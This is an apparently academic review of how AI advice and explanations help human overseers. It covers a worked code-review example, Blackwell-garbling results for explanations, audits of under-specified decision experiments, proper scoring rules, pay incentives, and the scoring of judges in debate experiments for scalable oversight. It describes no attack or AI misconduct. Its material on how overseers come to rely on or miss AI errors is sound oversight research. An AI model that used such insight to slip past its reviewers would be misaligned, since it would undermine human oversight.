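Suppose a vendor offers a second code-review assistant. Like the first, it catches 80 of the 100 flawed changes in every 1,000, but it raises only 40 false alarms instead of 90. It is 94% accurate, compared with 89%, and following it loses 0.44 per change instead of 0.49. However, the reviewer also fails to suspect any of the 20 flaws it misses, so the reviewer has nothing to contribute and the best joint rule still loses 0.44. With the first assistant, the reviewer catches 12 of the 20 missed flaws, and the best joint rule reduces the loss from 0.49 to 0.412.

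A team should therefore choose the less accurate assistant if it keeps its reviewer, and the more accurate one if it plans to dismiss the reviewer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes the general point that a better score on a standard test is evidence that a model is worth more by itself, but the value of assistance depends on how much the AI's signal and the person's are worth together.

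Byun and Wilder report a real case with a similar result. They compared forecasts by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5 models for the results of 43 social science survey experiments, then combined the two with a cautious rule. Of the four prompts they tried, one asking for contrarian reasoning gave the least accurate model forecasts, with a mean squared error of 0.0351, but the best combined forecasts, with an error of 0.00490. The prompt with the most accurate model forecasts had an error of 0.0185 alone and 0.00519 when combined with people's forecasts. The contrarian forecasts were more useful because their errors tended to be in the opposite direction from people's.

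These gains are small. The contrarian prompt reduced error by about 6% from 0.00524, the lowest error achieved using people's forecasts without AI. Most of the total improvement came from adjusting those forecasts without AI, which cut their error by about half from 0.0104. With only 43 experiments, the ranking is suggestive at best.

Complementary value also assumes that people's own judgements stay the same once they have AI advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) cites research showing that informativeness is an incomplete measure when AI advice changes what people learn for themselves. A code reviewer who reads less carefully after the assistant has approved a change could lose some or all of the 0.078.

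### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent

An assistant often gives reasons along with its verdict. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that these reasons can be worth exactly nothing to an ideal agent. If the agent already has the case and the AI's prediction, and a program computes the explanation from those two, then

*L*(case, prediction, explanation) = *L*(case, prediction)

The argument rests on Blackwell's comparison of signals. A signal that someone could produce from another, without learning anything more about the state, is called a garbling and is never worth more than its source. Anyone with the case and the prediction could run the program to obtain the explanation, and anyone with all three could discard the explanation. The case and prediction together are therefore a garbling of all three, and vice versa, so adding the explanation leaves their value unchanged whatever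 the payoffs. This holds even if the program is random, provided that the randomness is unrelated to the state, so the result also covers text that a language model writes by random sampling.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman add a corollary. If the agent can see everything that went into the AI's prediction, the prediction adds nothing either.

This is consistent with the value of 0.41 for the assistant's flag, which was calculated for an agent who saw only the flag, not the code. An ideal agent who had the code and knew how often every possible piece of code contains a serious flaw would need neither the assistant nor the reviewer.

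The result applies to much of the help that overseers receive. An assistant usually writes a critique or summary from material the overseer also has, and a debate about a text the judge can read also draws on shared material. A critique might point out that line 40 of a program reads past the end of a list, but an overseer with enough time and skill could find this in the code. Similarly, a mathematical proof contains nothing that does not follow from its axioms, but most people still need to read it. Such help must therefore be valuable because the overseer's time and skill are limited. Its value can be very large, but nobody can measure it by studying the critiques alone.

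Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds of limited agent who can benefit from explanations. The first takes in the case imperfectly, like a tired reviewer who reads 300 lines of code and absorbs half of them. An explanation helps this reviewer if the truth is easier to work out from the explanation than from the code. The second has accurate beliefs but often fails to choose the best action. An explanation may help this agent recognise when the AI is right and adopt its answer.

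Someone who knows nothing about the task or the AI's reliability has no basis for telling a good explanation from a bad one. An explanation can help them only if it directly conveys something about the truth, such as the probability that the AI is right. This is awkward for scalable oversight, which is meant for work beyond the overseer's own ability. Critiques can help there only if the overseer can still check parts of them or knows something about how far to trust them.

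Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that this is too narrow. For example, telling people the AI's average accuracy may improve their decisions by showing them when to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't help them verify the answer in a particular case.

### Where the result stops applying

The proof requires the overseer to have all the information the explanation draws on. An assistant that has run the tests, read the rest of the program or searched the web may have facts the reviewer lacks. If the critique reports that a test failed, that is a new signal and may be valuable even to an ideal agent. In a debate about a document the judge cannot read, every accurate quotation is also a new signal.

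Many cases are less clear. Suppose a change is 5,000 lines long and the reviewer has ten minutes. If the analyst treats everything on the screen as the reviewer's signal, a summary formally adds nothing, but if the analyst counts only the lines the reviewer has read, the summary may add a great deal of information. Either choice is legitimate, but a study should state which it makes, because the benchmark is much more demanding when the signal includes all 5,000 lines.

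General knowledge raises a similar difficulty. A language model may have learned in training that a certain library function is unsafe. The ideal agent already knows the full relationship between code and flaws, so it gains nothing from a warning about the function, but a reviewer who has never heard of the problem learns something important. Such a warning fills a gap in the overseer's knowledge of the information model rather than supplying a missing fact about the case.

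### Three values of an explanation

Since an explanation can be worthless in theory and useful in practice, Guo, Ustun and Hullman measure three quantities.

The theoretical value is how much the ideal agent gains over the no-information baseline by having the case itself. It is the same for every explanation because it measures the most that any method could extract from the case.

The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's unaided decisions do not already capture. An analyst can estimate it after collecting those decisions, before showing anyone an explanation.

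The behavioural value is the change in people's average payoff when they receive the explanation. Measuring it requires an experiment that randomly assigns who receives the explanation.

The hospital records and chest X-rays illustrate the first two. A biopsy earns 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and skipping it earns 0.5. The ideal agent's 25% gain from the patient's information is a theoretical value of about 0.12. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the recorded decisions alone gave an ideal agent almost no useful information. The decisions did improve its score when it also had one of the explanations, much as the reviewer's suspicion becomes useful when combined with the flag.

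Guo, Ustun and Hullman generated the "decisions" by applying a simple rule to written radiology reports, and they defined the disease by blood tests, so this isn't a finding about doctors. They also compared four kinds of explanation, two that scored the importance of the model's inputs and two that showed similar past cases. None added much to the decisions by itself, so any benefit would have to come from helping a doctor read the X-ray. No doctor saw the explanations, so their behavioural value remains unknown.

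All three quantities are available for two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people's unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room for help. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In Bansal and colleagues' study of the sentiment of product reviews, most explanations had almost no complementary value of their own, and none clearly improved accuracy. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that an analyst could have predicted this lack of improvement before running the study.

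In the hotel study, highlighting ten words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, although random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake. The confidence interval, from 3 to 10 points, overlaps with the one for the real highlights, from 7 to 13. Some of the gain from the real highlights may therefore have had little to do with which words they marked.

The behavioural value can exceed the theoretical value. The reviewer who acts on suspicion alone loses 0.98 per change. If the flag cut that loss to 0.45, the behavioural value would be 0.53, more than the 0.488 that the flag and the suspicion together are worth to an ideal agent. This can happen because the reviewer's starting loss is 0.08 higher than the loss from rejecting every change. Guo, Ustun and Hullman regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the base rate could have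 produced part of the improvement.

Their last demonstration concerns interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. The task was to tell from a prompt and a model's reply whether that model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations described one to five of the most important internal features, which they extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into more readable parts.

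The information in these explanations increased up to three features and then levelled off. The judge's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, then rose by 2 percentage points with three, 3 with four and 4 with five. The fourth and fifth features therefore seem to have helped the judge without adding any information an ideal agent could use. The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person, so the experiment doesn't show whether human auditors would respond the same way.

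The garbling result may not hold for audits like this one. It assumes that the model is known and a fact about the case is unknown, but here the model itself is unknown. Two models could give the same reply to the same prompt and still differ internally, so the internal features can provide evidence that the prompt and reply do not contain.

### Pointing to the cases where the AI adds something

Complementary value is an average, but an overseer handles one case at a time, so Guo and colleagues define a version for single cases. They take all the cases in which the signal has a particular value, such as "no flag", and compute how much the ideal agent gains in those cases from knowing the signal as well as the person's decision, compared with knowing the decision alone.

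In the code example, all of the assistant's complementary value comes from the changes it doesn't flag. An agent who knows only the reviewer's verdicts rejects everything. It would still reject the 170 flagged changes after seeing the flags, so the flags add nothing. On the 830 unflagged changes, knowing that there is no flag lets the agent accept the 656 that the reviewer doesn't suspect. This reduces its total loss on those 830 changes from 810 to 322, or by 0.59 per change.

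A real reviewer who accepts everything that looks clean already makes the best choice on every unflagged change. This reviewer needs the flag on the 104 changes that the assistant flags and the reviewer does not suspect, where rejecting instead of accepting cuts the loss from 640 to 72. A display that used the single-case measure to direct this reviewer's attention would point to the wrong changes, because the measure shows where the AI adds to the best use of the person's decisions, which may not be where the person makes mistakes.

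Guo and colleagues used the single-case measure to build an explanation method. SHAP, a common method, shows how much each feature of a case pushed the AI's prediction up or down. Their variant, ILIV-SHAP, estimates how much each feature contributes to the prediction's complementary value. It also uses the Shapley formula, but to compare the prediction's value with and without each feature. A feature that strongly affects the prediction can still score low if people already take it into account.

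They tested it in an online experiment with 421 people in the United States. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised each estimate after seeing an AI's prediction. Smaller errors earned a larger bonus. Two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, appeared as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales, so people could infer little from them.

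One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were nearly identical, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the price. But ideal use of the six-feature model would have reduced the error of people's own guesses by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the four-feature model. Participants saw no explanation, a table of SHAP values, or the same table with highlights on the features that ILIV-SHAP picked out.

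The table shows how far people's average error fell after they saw the AI's prediction, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Six-feature AI (more complementary) | Four-feature AI (less complementary) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All conditions | 6.24 | 5.96 |

For the six-feature AI, the highlights improved the result by about one point over both plain SHAP (p = 0.002) and no explanation (p = 0.010). With highlights, that AI also helped more than the four-feature one (p < 0.001). The tests treat all 5,052 revised guesses as independent, although each person made 12 of them, so the p-values are probably too small.

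Guo and colleagues conclude that the AI with more complementary information leads to greater improvements, but their overall comparison does not establish this because the 0.28-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.555). Without highlights, the four-feature AI, which had less information to add, did slightly better than the other AI. Choosing a model by its complementary value therefore helped only when the display also highlighted the extra information. Results for the four-feature AI were about one point worse with highlights than without them.

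People's errors fell by roughly 6 points with either model, more than either model's complementary value. The two models probably helped about equally because much of the improvement came from correcting people's poor use of the four features they could already understand, which both models could do.

A larger, older dataset gives the measure some support. Vodrahalli and colleagues had 1,088 people make 34,783 judgements on four kinds of question, with and without an AI's advice. Guo and colleagues used these data to compare the complementary value of the advice with the actual fall in people's mean squared error.

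| Task | Complementary value | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

People improved the most on the two tasks where the advice had the most complementary information. But they gained more than twice as much on the cities task as on the census task, although the advice on cities had less of it. The fall in error was also only 12% to 37% of the complementary value. In the house-price experiment, Guo and colleagues gave the AI information that people did not have, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. They leave it to future work to test the highlights in real use, where the person or the AI may have private information.

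## What must overseers be told, and how should they be scored?

Unlike the ideal agent, real reviewers have to find out how often changes are flawed, how often the assistant errs and how bad each mistake is. If reviewers in a study are told only that the assistant is 89% accurate, it would be unfair to conclude that they trusted it too much, because assistants with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes and so warrant different levels of trust.

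The assistant in the example makes 110 mistakes per 1,000 changes: 20 missed flaws and 90 false alarms. Another assistant could miss 90 flaws, raise 20 false alarms and have the same accuracy. A change that the first assistant passes has a 2.4% chance of containing a flaw, so a reviewer with no other information should accept it. If the second assistant passes a change, the chance is 9.3%, and the reviewer should reject it. Even careful reviewers cannot tell from the accuracy figure which assistant they have.

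### Enough information to find the best decision

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that a study may call people's decisions biased or flawed only if it gave them enough information to work out the best decision in principle. This means that an ideal agent could have worked it out from the same information, even if no ordinary person would.

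Participants need to know the possible actions, the possible states, the payoffs and something about how the signals relate to the states. Researchers can convey that relationship by giving base rates and error rates, a sample of past cases with their outcomes, or a probability with each case.

Hullman and colleagues expand their imaginary flight-booking experiment to show how easily a study can miss the requirement. Each of 500 participants decides whether to book 20 flights. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or decline a punctual one, so they should decline a flight when a delay is more likely than not. They see the flight's details, an AI's prediction and a number described as "the model's confidence in its prediction". The researchers tell them that the AI's predictions are correct for 80% of the flights, but not how many flights are late, and give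 no feedback. Some participants also see an explanation of how the flight's features influenced the prediction. This group follows wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the participants cannot work out the chance of a delay. The confidence number is the probability that the AI is right given the flight's features, without accounting for which outcome it predicted. Suppose the AI reports 80% confidence for 1,000 flights. It predicts that 800 will be punctual and is right about 720 of them, and it predicts that 200 will be late and is right about 80. Overall it is right about 800 of the 1,000, which matches the reported confidence. But when it predicts a delay, the chance of one is only 40%, and the participant should book. A participant who takes 80% to be the chance of a delay will decline,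 and in most of these cases the researchers will record that the participant followed wrong advice.

(If the confidence number were exact for every combination of features, and the AI always made the same prediction from the same features, participants could derive the chance of a delay after all. In practice such numbers are usually right only on average over many cases, and the description doesn't tell participants what the average covers.)

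Researchers can fix this by calculating the confidence given both the features and the prediction, and telling participants that they did so. In the example, the display would then show 40% confidence for a predicted delay. Participants would no longer need the base rate, which Hullman and colleagues think might confuse them. Alternatively, researchers could leave the number unchanged and show participants past flights with the AI's predictions and the outcomes.

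A code reviewer needs slightly more than this. Knowing that a flag means a 47% chance of a flaw helps, but the reviewer also has to combine the flag with their own suspicions, so they need to know how reliable those are. They could learn this from feedback, but only slowly, because in 50 changes they will see on average just one flaw that the assistant missed. Hullman and colleagues note that studies relying on feedback tend to need many trials, and the rarer the failures, the more trials they need.

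### An audit of 46 studies

To see how often researchers meet the requirement, Hullman and colleagues sampled 46 studies from a survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions. All had appeared at computing or computational-linguistics conferences between 2018 and 2021. Two members of the team split the coding and discussed the difficult cases.

Seven studies covered only questions with no correct answer, such as perceived fairness or musical taste. The other 39 set tasks with a correct answer, and all of them drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

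| Did participants have enough information to find the best decision? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| The paper gives too little detail to tell | 4 |

Only 10 of the 39 studies posed a well-defined problem in at least one condition. Even when participants had enough information, some of it was often wrong. Researchers would tell participants the AI's accuracy on one set of cases, then show them another set on which its accuracy was different.

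The audit also checked whether researchers scored decisions by the same rule they used to pay for them. Only seven of the 39 did so throughout, and 14 paid everyone a flat amount. A mismatch can make good decisions look bad. If a team pays code reviewers for each correct decision, the reviewers' best policy is to reject only the changes that are both flagged and suspicious. If the team then scores those decisions by the damage they cause, reviewers who follow that policy lose 1.06 per change, compared with the benchmark of 0.412, and would wrongly seem to have neglected the assistant.

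According to the published coding, four of the 39 studies passed both tests in full. Two of the studies that did not were discussed earlier. Bansal and colleagues' study of law-school questions and product reviews gave participants a well-defined problem but evaluated them by a different rule. Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews gave enough information in only some conditions and also used a different rule.

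The sample behind these figures ends before chatbots became common and includes no debate experiments. Only one person coded each study, apart from the hard cases, so there is no measure of how often a second coder would have agreed. But 25 clear failures are too many to attribute to coding disagreements.

### What an under-specified study can still show

A study that fails the requirement can still measure the AI's effect. If researchers randomly assign some reviewers to receive flags, and those reviewers catch more flaws than the others, then the flags caused the improvement. This conclusion doesn't require a comparison with an ideal agent. However, Hullman and colleagues argue that the researchers cannot conclude that the reviewers without flags decided badly, because the researchers judged those reviewers by information the reviewers were never given.

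Hullman and colleagues argue that study participants, even experts, should be given information such as base rates. Experts do bring their own knowledge. A frequent flyer knows roughly how often planes are late, and an experienced developer knows how often AI-written code breaks. Telling them might also make an experiment less realistic, since nobody gives them base rates at work. But without this information, Hullman and colleagues reply, a study partly tests whether participants happen to share the researchers' assumptions. People who make different guesses about the task are in effect solving different problems, and the researchers cannot separate those differences from differences in skill.

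This reply is especially strong for oversight experiments, because researchers often include more failures than people would meet at work. Suppose that half the changes in a study are flawed, instead of 10%. Even a change with no flag and no suspicion would then have a 10% chance of a flaw, and with a missed flaw 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy would be to reject everything. An expert who relied on experience and accepted the clean-looking changes would score badly, because flaws are more common in the study than in the work they learned from.

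The objection does show that researchers shouldn't assume experts have no prior knowledge, which is why Hullman and colleagues want to count people's independent judgements as a signal.

### Scoring a stated probability

Researchers who ask reviewers for a probability instead of a yes-or-no decision need a rule for scoring the answer, and some natural rules encourage reviewers to report a probability they don't believe.

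One such rule charges the distance between the stated probability *q* and the truth, counting a flawed change as 1 and a sound one as 0. If the reviewer believes that the chance of a flaw is *p*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*)

Whenever *p* is below one half, this is smallest at *q* = 0. A reviewer who thinks there is a 6.9% chance of a flaw and one who thinks there is a 47% chance both do best to report 0%, so an extreme answer under this rule is not a sign of overconfidence.

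Under a proper scoring rule, nobody can expect to gain by misreporting a belief. If every false report also has a strictly worse expected score than the honest one, the rule is strictly proper. The two best-known rules of this kind are the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, and the logarithmic rule. Written as losses, they are

| Rule | Loss if flawed | Loss if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | (1 − *q*)² | *q*² |
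| Logarithmic | −log *q* | −log(1 − *q*) |

For the quadratic rule, the proof that honesty is best takes one line. A reviewer who believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected loss of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The reviewer cannot change the second term, which reflects real uncertainty about the code. The first term is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *p*, so only the honest report minimizes expected loss. Misreporting increases the expected loss by the square of the difference between the report and the belief.

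The logarithmic rule penalizes misplaced certainty much more severely than the quadratic rule. Someone who reports a 0% chance that a change is flawed, when it is, has an infinite loss under the logarithmic rule but a loss of 1 under the quadratic rule.

### Every payoff table contains a scoring rule

A team that already has a payoff table can turn it into a proper scoring rule. The reviewer states a probability, the team takes the action with the highest expected payoff at that probability, and the reviewer receives the resulting payoff. In the code example, a stated probability above 1/21 counts as a rejection and one below it as an acceptance.

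| Report | Loss if flawed | Loss if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.8% | 20 | 0 |
| Above 4.8% | 0 | 1 |

This rule is proper because an honest report always leads to the best action given the reviewer's belief, while a false report leads to the same action or a worse one. It isn't strictly proper, since reports of 5% and 95% receive the same score. Hullman and colleagues therefore suggest also collecting probabilities under a strictly proper rule, to detect differences in understanding that a threshold misses.

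The familiar rules are themselves built from thresholds. Imagine a large crowd of decision-makers who all read the same report *q*, each with a different threshold θ between 0 and 1. Each rejects the change if *q* is above their threshold. A false alarm loses them 2θ and a missed flaw loses them 2(1 − θ), which are the stakes that make θ the right threshold. If the change is sound, everyone whose threshold is below *q* wrongly rejects it, and the crowd's total loss is

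∫ from 0 to *q* of 2θ dθ = *q*²

If the change is flawed, everyone whose threshold is above *q* wrongly accepts it, for a total of

∫ from *q* to 1 of 2(1 − θ) dθ = (1 − *q*)²

These are the two quadratic losses. The derivation comes from *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), which obtains the logarithmic rule the same way, but with more weight on people with extreme thresholds.

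Extending 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues, Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of threshold rules, and every such sum is proper. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares this to Fourier analysis, which builds complicated functions out of simple waves. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirms the link numerically in a simulated betting game. For one way of averaging forecasts, the shortfall from an ideal forecaster was 0.0891 bits per round, whether calculated directly from the logarithmic score or by adding up the weighted losses at every threshold.

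Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give people with different stakes. The quadratic rule weights every threshold equally, so half its weight goes to people for whom a false alarm is worse than a missed flaw, which would be true of few code reviewers. The logarithmic rule weights each threshold by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which gives the code reviewer's threshold of 1/21 about five and a half times the weight of a threshold of 1/2. Flores and colleagues describe this as putting more weight on rare but high-consequence decisions. The rule gives the same extra weight to the opposite extreme, where a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss.

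### When a good score hides a costly mistake

Suppose a reviewer finds a change suspicious but the assistant hasn't flagged it. The chance of a flaw is 6.9%, and the reviewer reports 4%. Under the quadratic rule, this error adds only (0.069 − 0.04)², or less than 0.001, to the expected loss. But 4% is below the 4.8% threshold for rejecting a change, so the team accepts one it should have rejected. Accepting has an expected loss of 1.38 and rejecting 0.93, so the same error adds about 0.45 to the team's expected loss.

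A much larger error can be harmless. The table shows the expected extra loss from three misreports, using natural logarithms for the logarithmic rule.

| Chance of a flaw | Report | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Code-review payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 4% | 0.0008 | 0.009 | 0.45 |
| 73% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1.2% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite | 0 |

The quadratic rule scores the report of 30% more than 200 times worse than the report of 4%, even though the team rejects the change at 30%, just as it would at 6.9%. The logarithmic rule ranks those two errors in the same order, and it gives the third a very large penalty although that error also leaves the decision unchanged. Averaging over thresholds explains all three rows. Reporting 4% instead of 6.9% affects only people whose thresholds lie between those two figures. They make up less than 3% of the imaginary crowd, but the code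 reviewer is one of them.

Strictly proper rules can also rank forecasts differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives an example where the quadratic and logarithmic rules rank two sets of real forecasts in opposite orders, and finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule in general. Researchers who know the payoffs have a reason to prefer the rule those payoffs define, at least for evaluation.

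They don't have to pay people by that rule, however. Hullman and colleagues normally want the same rule for pay and evaluation, but they make an exception for probabilities collected under a proper rule, which gives people a reason to report their real beliefs. Researchers can later apply any payoff table to those beliefs without misinterpreting them. A study of code review could therefore pay reviewers by the quadratic rule and report its results in terms of missed flaws and false alarms.

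That method measures what the reviewers' beliefs would be worth if someone acted on them correctly. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes, the threshold account assumes that decision-makers set the optimal threshold for their stakes. A real reviewer might correctly report 6.9% and then accept the change because a flaw seems unlikely. To catch this mistake, a study needs to record the decision as well as the probability.

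### Paying people to look

Under a proper rule, people score best on average by reporting what they believe, but the rule may give them little reason to find out what they should believe. Suppose a company pays reviewers 10 cents for each correct decision. A reviewer who accepts every change without reading it is right 90% of the time and earns 9 cents per change. A reviewer who studies every change and uses both signals as accurately as possible is right 93% of the time and earns 9.3 cents. If reading a change takes five minutes, an hour of careful work earns an extra 3.6 cents. A higher flat fee would not help, because both reviewers would receive it.

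If reviewers ignored the assistant in this situation, researchers would learn little about people's ability to use it. Drawing on Wu and colleagues' work, Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers should expect weak effects whenever the signals add little to expected pay. They are replying to some critics who have concluded from such results that paying participants for performance is pointless. Researchers could find the problem before the study starts by using Hullman's check of the gap between baseline and benchmark, measured in pay.

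A payment rule that reflects the stakes gives a stronger incentive for the same budget. Suppose the company pays 13.4 cents per change and deducts 10 cents for each unit of loss, so that a false alarm costs the reviewer 10 cents and a missed flaw costs $2. The best policy still earns about 9.3 cents per change, but rejecting every change unread earns only 4.4. The reward for using the signals rises from 0.3 cents per change to 4.9, or about 16 times as much.

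The drawback is that a single missed flaw cancels the earnings from about 21 changes. Even a reviewer who used the signals perfectly would miss eight flaws per 1,000 changes, so careful reviewers would sometimes lose money through bad luck. Reviewers can also earn most of the reward by copying the assistant, which earns 8.5 cents per change. Reading the code as well adds 0.8 cents per change, or about 9 cents an hour, so a reviewer who skims may be responding sensibly to the pay.

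Few researchers appear to make such calculations. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by paid online workers, published up to November 2023. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus. Accuracy was the most common measure of performance, and researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the size of the bonus. One study paid an extra $5 to anyone who was right more than 65% of the time. A bonus like that would give the code reviewer no reason to read anything, since accepting every change gives 90% accuracy.

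The review found only five papers that discussed how researchers explained the payments to participants. In one, the researchers taught people that honest estimates would pay best and tested whether they had understood. In another, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone.

It is also unclear how strongly payments affect reliance on AI. Among the few studies that varied payments, Kaur and colleagues cite one that found that rewards affected overreliance and another that found no effect of stakes on trust in a model. The second study tested only a limited range of amounts, and the two used different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict.

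### How debate experiments paid their judges

Three experiments on debate show how oversight researchers have dealt with these problems. In each, people chose between two answers to a question about a story. They had little or no access to the story and relied on arguments and quotations supplied by others who had read it.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid judges bonuses based on their confidence and whether they were right. Judges moved a slider to one of seven positions, from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other, with abstention in the middle. At first, a fully confident judge gained 60 cents for a correct answer and lost 60 cents for a wrong one, while abstaining earned 15 cents. The researchers designed these payments so that judges should abstain unless they were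 at least 60% sure. Judges abstained too rarely, so the researchers changed the payments to make abstaining better for anyone less than 75% sure.

This payoff table has several thresholds that anyone can check. Based on the published expected bonuses, abstaining breaks even at about 57% and 71% confidence, somewhat lower than the stated figures, because the researchers compared the options only at steps of five percentage points. A judge who was 73% sure and chose an answer was therefore maximizing their expected bonus, although the researchers meant such judges to abstain.

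After the change, abstentions rose from about 7–8% of judgements to 20–26%. Wrong answers fell from 17–21% to 13–14%, and correct ones fell from 72–75% to 61–67%. The same group of judges therefore looked more accurate under the old rule and more careful under the new one. Money may not explain the whole shift, because the researchers also told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often. In an earlier survey, some judges had said they disliked appearing indecisive or thought the goal was to pick the answer that sounded more correct, so they had not been working on the decision problem set by the bonus table.

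Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, scored judges with a logarithmic rule and charged them for time:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who gives 90% to the correct answer scores −0.15 before the charge, and one who gives it 10% scores −3.32. A bar chart on the screen showed judges what they would score if either answer turned out to be correct. Michael and colleagues prove that the rule is strictly proper. The charge doesn't affect this because, when the judge reports, it is the same whatever probability they give.

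The charge was meant to keep the debaters from quoting until they had revealed the whole story, which would remove the knowledge gap that the experiment was meant to test. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 because a judge who is 90% confident would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points. But judges cannot know in advance that their confidence will rise, because if they could, they should raise it at once. Suppose that a judge at 90% expects another round to move them to 95% with probability two thirds and to 80% with probability one third. The round would improve the expected score by only 0.037, which is less than the charge, so the judge should stop.

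The penalty was therefore larger than it appeared, which may help explain why judges often stopped too early. In a third of the cases they got wrong, judges had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges also stopped early because judging another round took time and effort that the score did not include.

The judges received an hourly wage regardless of their scores, and their incentive was a place on a leaderboard. By the audit's standards this would probably count as flat pay, although a public ranking can matter to people, especially to the university debaters who made up most of the participants. The judges were otherwise well informed. They knew that exactly one of the two answers was correct and that each debater was equally likely to be defending it, and they learned the right answer after every debate.

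*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that judges found a quadratic score confusing. The 30 workers, who earned $35 an hour throughout, saw the score during a week of training, and many believed that the best strategy was to be as confident as possible every time. That would have been correct if the penalty had been the distance from the truth, but it was a mistake because the rule squared that distance. A scoring rule can encourage honesty only in people who understand it or who believe the researcher who tells them that honesty is best.

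The researchers removed the score and asked the remaining 21 judges to give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. The judges practised for one to two hours on a calibration game, paid at their usual hourly rate. In the main experiment, neither their pay nor any visible score depended on their answers.

| Experiment | Score shown to judges | Effect on pay | Limit on time |
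|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Bonus table with an option to abstain | Up to 60 cents gained or lost per question | Five minutes per judgement |
| Michael and colleagues | Logarithmic, with leaderboard | None | 0.05 points per extra round |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* | Quadratic in training, then none | None | No charge |

The answer format can also limit what a study can measure. Judges in the third experiment chose probabilities in steps of 5%, from 5% to 95%. That scale is reasonable for a choice between two equally likely answers, but it would be useless for the code reviewer, whose threshold is 4.8%, because even the lowest report would count as a rejection.

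Charging for time does carry over to code review. When the assistant flags a change, the best policy is to reject it whatever the reviewer thinks, so reading it cannot improve the decision. Reading the 830 unflagged changes in every 1,000 reduces the total loss by 78, or 0.094 per change. Suppose that one unit of loss equals $100, so that a missed flaw costs the company $2,000, and that the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour. Reading an unflagged change is then worth $9.40, which pays for between five and six minutes of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer needs longer than that to form a useful suspicion, the company does better to accept the change unread.

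## Do overseers trust the AI too much, or in the wrong cases?

Reviewers who know the base rate, the assistant's error rates and the payoffs can still use the assistant badly. They may follow it too often or too rarely, or follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong changes. Researchers have worried most about overreliance, which means following AI too often.

### What experiments have found

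*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well the two did together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

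| Human-AI team compared with | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

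AI help clearly improved people's performance, but on average the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (the best-single-source baseline). The losses occurred in the kind of work overseers do, where they choose between a few options, such as accepting or rejecting, and the AI is often better at the task than they are.

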